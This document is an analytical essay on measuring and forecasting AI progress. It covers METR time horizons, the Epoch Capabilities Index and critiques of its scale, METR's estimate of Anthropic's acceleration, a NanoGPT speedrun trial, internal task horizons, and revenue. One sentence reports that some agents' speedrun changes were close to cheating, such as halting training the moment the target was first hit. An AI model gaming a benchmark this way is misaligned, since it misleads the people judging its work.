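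Later results show the instability more clearly. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which gives a slope of about 0.585. Against the same baseliners, the formula gives it a human-relative horizon of roughly 1,100 hours, several million times shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's, although Mythos is clearly the stronger model. METR's 16 hours is a lower bound, and replacing it with 24 hours would raise the human-relative horizon to about 250 years. The task suite changed between the two models, which adds some error, but far too little to explain differences this large.

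Comparing success rates at a task length METR has tested avoids the problem. For 16-hour tasks, the fitted curves give success rates of just under 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 22% for the baseliners and about 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. So Claude had passed these baseliners on long tasks, though better-paid baseliners might well have matched it.

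## Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Time horizons and human shares both require people to do the tasks, which is slow and expensive. A capability index needs only AI models' existing benchmark scores. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind it.

### Joining tests that overlap

Old benchmarks are too easy to separate today's models, and old models score about zero on today's benchmarks. But neighbouring generations of models and tests overlap, so researchers can join the tests into one long scale. The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b with the logistic curve used earlier for single tasks, now with a separate slope for each benchmark:

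$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C is the model's latent ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark discriminates between models. If its questions are all about equally hard, α is large and a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. To go from 12% to 88%, a model needs four more units of ability if α is 1 and two more if α is 2.

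Solving the formula for ability turns a score s into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

$$C_m - D_b = \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first is ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 0.99 units below it, so they are about three units apart.

The same arithmetic can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard test, and a model released between them scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder. The new model is then three units more capable than the old one.

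Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' abilities. They had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores for only about a fifth of the possible pairs. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better.

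### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The predicted scores depend only on α(C − D). Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged, and so does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes. The data therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

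On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI rescales the scores to more convenient numbers, with GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the first scale but 19% higher on the second, so percentage differences between scores aren't meaningful. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is nearly twice the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 on both scales, so the sizes of jumps can be compared, as long as the logistic curve is the right one.

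### One number for many skills

A single number for each AI model predicts most benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted model explained 81% of the variation on average. The prediction errors often depend on the developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. They did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. An analysis that Ho and colleagues cite found a second component in the scores, strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and maths, which its author called "Claudiness".

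Developers might also train their models to do well on popular tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models' measured abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The choice of benchmarks is a more basic limitation. The index treats each benchmark as one item, so splitting one into two similar halves would double its weight. Most of the tests cover subjects such as maths, coding and reasoning, and speed and price don't count. The list also changes. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives 37 for the ECI, and a later essay gives about 50.

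### The record so far

These ECI scores come from several of Epoch AI's tables, which differ slightly from one edition to the next:

| Model | Release | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The latest published frontier score is GPT-6 Astra's, from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Individual scores are uncertain by several points. For example, the interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year of progress.

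Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 14 points a year since September 2024.

The growth rates in the original paper allow a rough test of the trend. One of the paper's units is worth about 23 ECI points. At the paper's average rate since 2023, 0.55 units a year, the frontier would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 164 by the time GPT-6 Astra came out. At its rate since April 2024, 0.69 units a year, the frontier would have reached 167, the score that GPT-6 Astra got. The faster trend therefore did well for a year, but the two forecasts differ by less than the uncertainty in one model's score.

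### The same models on two scales

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and METR's 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes. The horizon doubled 5.9 times, so each doubling corresponds to about 4 ECI points. If the ECI rises 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 99 to 106 days, close to METR's estimate of 89 days since 2024. Linear growth in the ECI can therefore describe the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon.

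Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models in METR's data and checked it on the rest. With the horizon in minutes and C on the paper's own scale, it is

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Applied to four models from the paper, the formula gives these horizons, next to METR's own values on its original suite:

| Model | Ability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
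| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | about 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 110 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 137 min |

Ability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Converting ability to a horizon is still imprecise for a single model. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5. At 4 points per doubling of the horizon, that implies a horizon of about 64 hours, whereas Faisal's report implied about 40.

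A forecaster looking at a chart of the ECI would probably expect next year's gain to be about as large as this year's, while one looking at a chart of time horizons in hours would see each year's gain far exceed all the earlier ones. The two forecasts agree when extended to the same date. At 15 points a year, the ECI reaches 200 in late 2028, 33 points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain corresponds to about eight more doublings of the time horizon, which would lengthen a 40-hour horizon to 10,000 hours, or five work-years.

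An ECI score of 200 sounds much less dramatic than the ability to complete a five-year project, partly because the score has no meaning on its own. To estimate what an AI with a given score could do, forecasters often convert the score into a time horizon, but their forecasts then have all the problems of time horizons.

Ho and colleagues extrapolate to an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and convert it into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval match their formula only if a week has 168 hours, so readers who assume working weeks will greatly underestimate the forecast horizon. At an ability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours but nearly a full work-year.

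An index can forecast benchmark scores without any such conversion. If a test is 15 points harder than one on which the best current model would score 50%, the best model in a year should score about 50% on it if the trend continues. This method works poorly for the newest tests. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for those tests are too high because almost no model has scored well on them yet, so the forecast dates would tend to be too late.

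### The bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two joined straight lines to the frontier scores. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for counting a change as an acceleration. When they tried the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, so this result alone is weak evidence that progress sped up.

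Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more careful check with four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each metric, the researchers fitted eight curves to the early data and used them to predict the later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

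Progress sped up on three of the four metrics. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted these three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line predicted it best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would be hard to detect. The three metrics that sped up are mostly about maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

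A forecaster also needs to know whether the pace of progress changed once, in 2024, or has kept increasing since. The two straight lines imply a single change, but several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well, so the data don't show which is right.

### The case against the vertical axis

Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that we can learn much about AI from the bend. He first argues that the ECI's intervals come from the logistic curve, which its designers chose by convention. With a slope of 1, going from 88% to 99% on a benchmark counts as 2.6 units, almost as much as going from 27% to 88%. If scores rose in a straight line with ability, the first gain would count for less than a fifth as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tried such a line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted benchmark scores as well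 as the logistic curve did.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem in practice. Most reasonable curves are nearly straight in the middle of the range, so using a different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but not the overall picture.

His larger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers want tests that separate the current frontier models, and since 2024 they have produced many new ones in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. An index that includes more of these tests gives more weight to those skills, so the new models' general ability seems to jump even if their other skills improve at the old rate.

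As evidence, Lewis compared the fitted slopes of older and newer tests. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply on average as earlier ones, or about twice as sharply when he removed the penalty on extreme values. The index corrects for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but the correction works only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. If the newer tests are really twice as sharp and the penalty makes the fit put them at only 1.5 times, the index would also exaggerate the gaps between newer models by about a third. That could explain part of a 90% acceleration, but not all of it.

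METR's time horizons bend at about the same time, but Lewis thinks the two metrics may share a fault, in which case their agreement isn't independent support. METR's suite combines very short tasks (SWAA) with longer ones (HCAST), and the bend comes at about the point where models had completed the short tasks and were being measured on the long ones. As with the ten-step task, a small gain in reliability per step becomes a large gain on a long task, so steady improvement in the models would raise the horizon faster on the long tasks than on the short ones.

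This argument is stronger for METR's horizons than for the ECI, because METR's formula has no separate slope for each set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The best models' horizons crossed that range in 2024 and early 2025, so some distortion is likely. But this should speed up the horizon's growth only while models cross that range. The horizon kept growing, from one hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in April 2026, a doubling every three and a half months. That growth could be an artefact only if the short and long tasks differ in a lasting way, as Lewis proposes.

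Lewis also offers an explanation for why horizons grow exponentially. The time people need seems to rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, so an AI whose ability rises steadily will complete exponentially longer tasks. On METR's suite, each extra 6 percentage points of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The exponential trend may therefore be due more to how the time people need grows with difficulty than to how AI improves.

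There is a good reason to prefer the logarithm of the time horizon to the horizon itself as a measure of ability. METR's corrected horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one version update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which would be strange. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, or about 5 ECI points. This argument relies on an intuition about how large the advance was.

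Such intuitions sometimes conflict with the index. Many people found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues put the first at 0.6 units on their scale and the second at 1.0. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the data on GPT-3 were too sparse. Lewis thinks the intervals don't measure how impressive a model is.

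He acknowledges that his evidence proves little. Newer benchmarks could discriminate more sharply between models even if the index's ability estimates are correct. Older benchmarks may seem to discriminate less only because most of the models tested on them score near the maximum. He also chose the 2024 cut-off himself, looked up some missing release dates, and didn't refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks.

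Epoch AI's cross-checks can't settle the dispute either. The maths index and METR's horizons use the same kind of logistic model and cover similar skills, so they may have the same distortion. Lewis sees WeirdML as a partial control because it is a single benchmark and its trend doesn't bend, but its history is too short for it to be a good one. Ho and colleagues found almost the same average growth when they dropped benchmarks at random, but this doesn't test Lewis's explanation, because random removal leaves the mix of old and new tests about the same. The most useful test would be a single wide-ranging benchmark with results from well before and well after 2024.

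One commenter on the essay said that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. The essay's argument undermines claims such as "progress doubled" more than forecasts of the index itself. If benchmark designers keep behaving as they have, the ECI may continue on its trend line even though nobody can say how much capability a point represents.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR made a consequential claim based on such an index in its assessment of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

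The headline figure, a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, comes from scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's broader judgement that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models matter a great deal here. According to The Indian Express, the data include three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The additional internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

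Since the spring, people had been asking whether Mythos was a single jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* used Anthropic's own scores to argue that the company had made half a year's usual progress in two months, but left open whether this was a temporary boost or a faster trend. Toby Ord still favours the temporary boost explanation, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that, Ord estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4.

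METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the later rise would be a correction, and the acceleration would be exaggerated. Other choices of method give results from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says almost every version came out at around 2.

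The public ECI shows little sign that the pace of progress has doubled. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose by about 16 points a year, barely faster than the earlier 14 to 15. This is a reason not to apply the 1.9 figure to AI as a whole, but it doesn't contradict METR, because Anthropic could have been catching up with other companies and its best models were unreleased.

### How much of it is due to AI?

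METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Adding that to the original pace gives about 1.7 times, which matches the speed-up that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI.

The evidence for this share is mostly indirect. With training compute ruled out, the other possible causes are a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough. Rodriguez says these might have started the acceleration but wouldn't have kept it going this long. The timing also fits, since Claude became able to write code alone for hours at about the time the acceleration began. But METR believes causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

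Employees who use the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. METR considers such reports hard to interpret. They can't be a direct measure of progress, because the reported 12-fold gain in productivity coincided with only a twofold gain in the pace of improvement. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, count work that adds little to the next model, or spend time waiting for experiments that run no faster than before.

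Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

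### What doubts about the scale do to the estimate

The 1.9 ratio of growth rates would be the same if AECI had a different zero or unit, but it assumes that a point represents as much capability at the top of the scale as lower down. If a point gained since October 2025 represents only 70% as much capability as an earlier one, the speed-up is 1.3. The whole acceleration would be an artefact if each recent point represented about half as much capability as an earlier one.

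Lewis's explanation of the 2024 bend doesn't directly explain a second bend, because METR's comparison period starts in March 2024 and most of it comes after reasoning tests became common. A similar explanation would require another change in the tests, perhaps the addition of new benchmarks that suit Anthropic's latest models. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR saw.

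The scale could also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores on maths benchmarks haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. Maths tests on which AI already scores close to the maximum can't show such an advance.

The estimate of AI's contribution depends on the same scale. If the true speed-up is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has raised the pace to about 1.3 times the old rate. The difference between 1.3 and 1.7 matters a lot to forecasters, because a bigger contribution from AI makes it more likely that each new model will speed up work on the next.

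Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answers Ord's objection by pointing out that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR also saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, which show how much less computation the company needs over time to reach the same performance. These records could avoid the problem of the scale because computation has a true zero, so "the requirement is falling twice as fast" would be meaningful without an index of ability. Public estimates are far too rough to replace those records. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year, but their estimates range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

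## Measures in money and in real work

A time horizon leaves out what the agent's work costs. Costs don't seem to have grown faster than horizons. If they had, part of METR's trend would only reflect companies spending more on each task. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. Even if 3% is the price of one attempt and half the attempts fail, a success costs about 6% of what a person would, though someone also has to spend time checking the results.

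Those tasks have a definite end, but much AI research consists of improving something that already works. For that research, the useful measure is how much improvement a given budget produces.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for work of this kind, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which a person and an agent, each given that amount to make a program faster, achieve the same improvement. With a smaller budget the agent usually achieves more, because it finds the easy improvements quickly, and with a larger budget the person does.

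If each 1% improvement takes c dollars of human work, a person with x dollars achieves x/c percent. Let A(x) be the agent's improvement, in percent, for the same money. The expenditure horizon x* is then the solution of

$$A(x^*) = \frac{x^*}{c}$$

Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and nothing after that, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. A person with $2,500 can match the agent, so the horizon is $2,500, but the agent saves only $2,000 because its own work costs $500. METR considers this saving, the largest value of cA(x) − x, somewhat closer than the horizon to the agent's economic value, but harder to estimate.

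An agent that beats people on a small budget may not beat them on a large one, even if a company uses the larger budget to run it again. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. If an agent can reach only some of the apples, a second run will find few that the first one missed. For the same reason, an agent will look worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on.

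Unlike METR's time horizon, this measure counts partial improvement and puts labour, computing and the use of the model in one unit. It needs a numerical goal, which much research lacks. It also stops working if agents' returns stop diminishing faster than people's, because the two curves then never cross. In that case, METR would report how many dollars an agent needs for each 1% of improvement.

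### A trial on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes in April 2026, in 82 successive records. In an earlier note, METR (2026) recommended contests like this because they resemble real AI research and have a long record of human effort.

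To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. They had spent about 24 hours on each, and the six records together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model read the code and discussion for every contribution and estimate the effort behind it. This gave 10 hours per 1%, which METR multiplied by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the six records by that factor. The corrected estimate was about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

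METR calls this estimate highly uncertain. The 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that range alone puts the estimate anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. One contestant also spent around 500 hours in a year thinking about and discussing ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours that METR counted. The true human cost is therefore probably higher, which would lengthen the agents' horizons.

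METR then ran six AI models from the 78th record, set in March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. Because training times vary by chance, METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as progress. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved final speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%, which would have cost $2,500 and $3,750 in human work.

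Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had continuous use of 32 graphics chips. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut the cost without changing the horizons much, since the agents had largely run out of ideas. But the horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost. In this table, the improvement at each horizon is the horizon divided by that cost:

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: improvement | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: improvement |
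| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold rise in the human cost lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 budget, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more. METR expects the improvement at the crossing to be more stable than the horizon. That is true between $2,500 and $10,000, but between $1,000 and $2,500 Opus 4.8's improvement rises elevenfold and the order of the two models reverses.

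The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but those ideas accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, leaving 0.9% and 0.5% respectively. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its training data, but described most of the changes as fiddling with settings. Some were close to cheating, such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target.

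The trial shows progress: two models from August 2025 made no improvement, but less than a year later models made useful contributions. These results can't be extrapolated as a trend, because METR ran each model only once and an exponential curve can't pass through the earlier models' zero improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, METR didn't test the newer GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

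A future trend would also depend on how much effort people need to make progress. METR found that as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, each 1% reduction took people about the same effort, but it doubts that this will last. If improvements become harder for people to find, agents' horizons could lengthen even if the agents are no better.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Timed contests are still much tidier than most work. OpenAI's success rates come from tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. In September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and that task length is the estimated time a person would need. The results leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. In the September figures, an agent could succeed with help, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's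 November figures are for agents working on their own.

Naam compares data of this kind with METR's trend. He finds that the horizon expected from a model's benchmark scores, at 80% success, is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which he takes from the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

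OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. The calculation that gave 50% horizons for its agents can also give 80% horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

So 12 minutes is plausible. The table is also relevant to Naam's claim that the gap is growing. The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly moved because the fitted curve became flatter. But all the data in this check come from tasks of at least two hours. A 16-minute horizon is far below that range, so the data barely constrain that part of the curve, which the estimate of how fast the gap is growing depends on.

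The gap's size has several causes besides the messiness of real work. One is that Naam converts ECI scores into benchmark horizons instead of measuring the horizons directly, and such conversions are imprecise for a single model. METR's own 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

The human times may differ even more. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's task lengths are times for employees who know the code, a 12-minute task there might take one of METR's baseliners 1 to 3.6 hours. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

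Success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If half of a team's requests were for monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half were for code to run models, where they succeed 25% of the time, the average would be 52%. If the team grew more confident and code rose to three-quarters of its requests, the average would fall to about 39% with no change in the agents.

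One objection Naam says he has received is that some tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With the slope used earlier for a 16-hour model, this would shorten the 80% horizon to about a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to two-thirds. If 20% of tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

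The rest of the gap is probably real. Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. The tasks are scored automatically, none requires coordination with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in few of them. Naam is right that managers shouldn't treat an 80% benchmark horizon as the length of task they can safely delegate. The factor of 33 is much less reliable as an estimate of how far METR's chart exaggerates, because it mixes the effect of messy work with differences in who does the task and how its length was estimated.

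Comparing growth rates at one company is fairer, because a constant error in the human times cancels out. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025. At 4 points per doubling, their benchmark horizon should double about every three months. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks doubled every five months. Performance on real work therefore seems to be improving more slowly than on benchmarks, though still exponentially, unless researchers have been delegating harder tasks of the same length.

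Google's figure is close to OpenAI's, but the two support each other only if the companies define tasks and success in similar ways. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI is automating some components with people still involved. Naam also lists the reply that Anthropic may be far ahead. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before fits that explanation, but it comes from an index of benchmarks. As Naam complains, Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its daily work.

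### Accepted projects and faster developers

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 jobs that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. The median job had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the jobs.

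At about the same time, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals in 47.6% of GDPval's comparisons. Both tests use paid work and human judges, but GDPval consists mostly of office documents, while many of the freelance jobs require video, sound or three-dimensional models. One unusable file can also make a whole freelance project fail. The 2.5% score predates all 2026 models and amounts to six jobs, so it is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 5%. Like the first scores on ARC-AGI-3, it is a poor starting point for a trend.

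Other studies measure how much time AI saves the people who use it. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

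METR published results for newer models in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. It also says that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. Suppose AI cuts the time for 30 out of 100 equally long tasks by 75% and for the other 70 by 4%. The average saving is about 25%, but if developers withhold those 30 tasks, even a perfectly randomised trial would measure only 4%.

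Many developers also run several agents at once. If four three-hour tasks run at the same time, the developer finishes one every 45 minutes on average, but a study that times each task separately records three hours per task. Both problems make the measured speed-up too small, and both get worse as the agents get better. A trend line through the two trials would therefore be misleading.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, the 40% answer implies a belief that each person gets 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much done with agents. If computing power limits the work, losing people matters less and the implied gain is smaller. The survey 
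collected opinions and did not time anyone's work, but how many colleagues to give up is a more concrete question than what multiplier to guess.

Counts of output need a similar conversion. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies productivity has more than doubled. The gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on what an extra line of code is worth.

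### Revenue as a capability metric

Companies report revenue in a unit with a true zero, and customers have an incentive not to pay for AI that doesn't help them. The AI Futures Project has observed that AI revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. As a formula, with R₀ the revenue today and ΔE the gain in points, this is

$$R = R_0 \cdot 10^{\Delta E/15}$$

Revenue then doubles every 4.5 points, while METR's time horizon doubles about every 4 points. At 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold a year and doubles every 3.6 months. The close match between the two metrics is less informative than it looks, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will have a steady relationship of this kind, even if neither affects the other.

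Revenue is price times the amount sold, and both can change while the models stay the same. If competition halves prices and customers use no more than before, revenue halves. An analyst who inferred capability from revenue would conclude that capability had fallen by 4.5 ECI points, or nearly four months of progress, although no model had become worse. A company can also gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the industry's total.

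Adoption takes time as well. A firm has to notice that a model is good enough, connect it to its own systems and teach people to use it, so part of this year's revenue comes from models that were available last year. If capability stopped improving tomorrow, sales would probably keep growing for some time. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate of a steady trend, but it initially hides a sudden acceleration or slowdown in capability, when forecasters most need to see it.

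Use can also grow much faster than capability. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices the company charges customers, and OpenAI puts the October figure at $2,400. Under the rule of tenfold per 15 points, that fourfold increase would imply a gain of 9 points in capability, but at the pace of OpenAI's own index, capability rises by fewer than 3 points in two months. GPT-6 Astra came out between those dates, which may explain some of the increase, but the researchers were also learning to run many agents at once. Their use was internal, so it earned OpenAI nothing, though paying customers could go through the same change later.

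### What happens to the forecast

A forecaster predicting when AI will complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) could extend any of the following trends. The first row uses the rough figure of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and the 80% benchmark row starts from Claude Mythos Preview.

| Trend | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark, 50% | 40 h, September 2026 | 3.6 months | April 2027 |
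| OpenAI's own tasks, 50%, at the benchmark's pace | 2.2 h, October 2026 | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 50% | 2.2 h, October 2026 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| Benchmark, 80% | 3.1 h, April 2026 | 3.6 months | end of 2027 |
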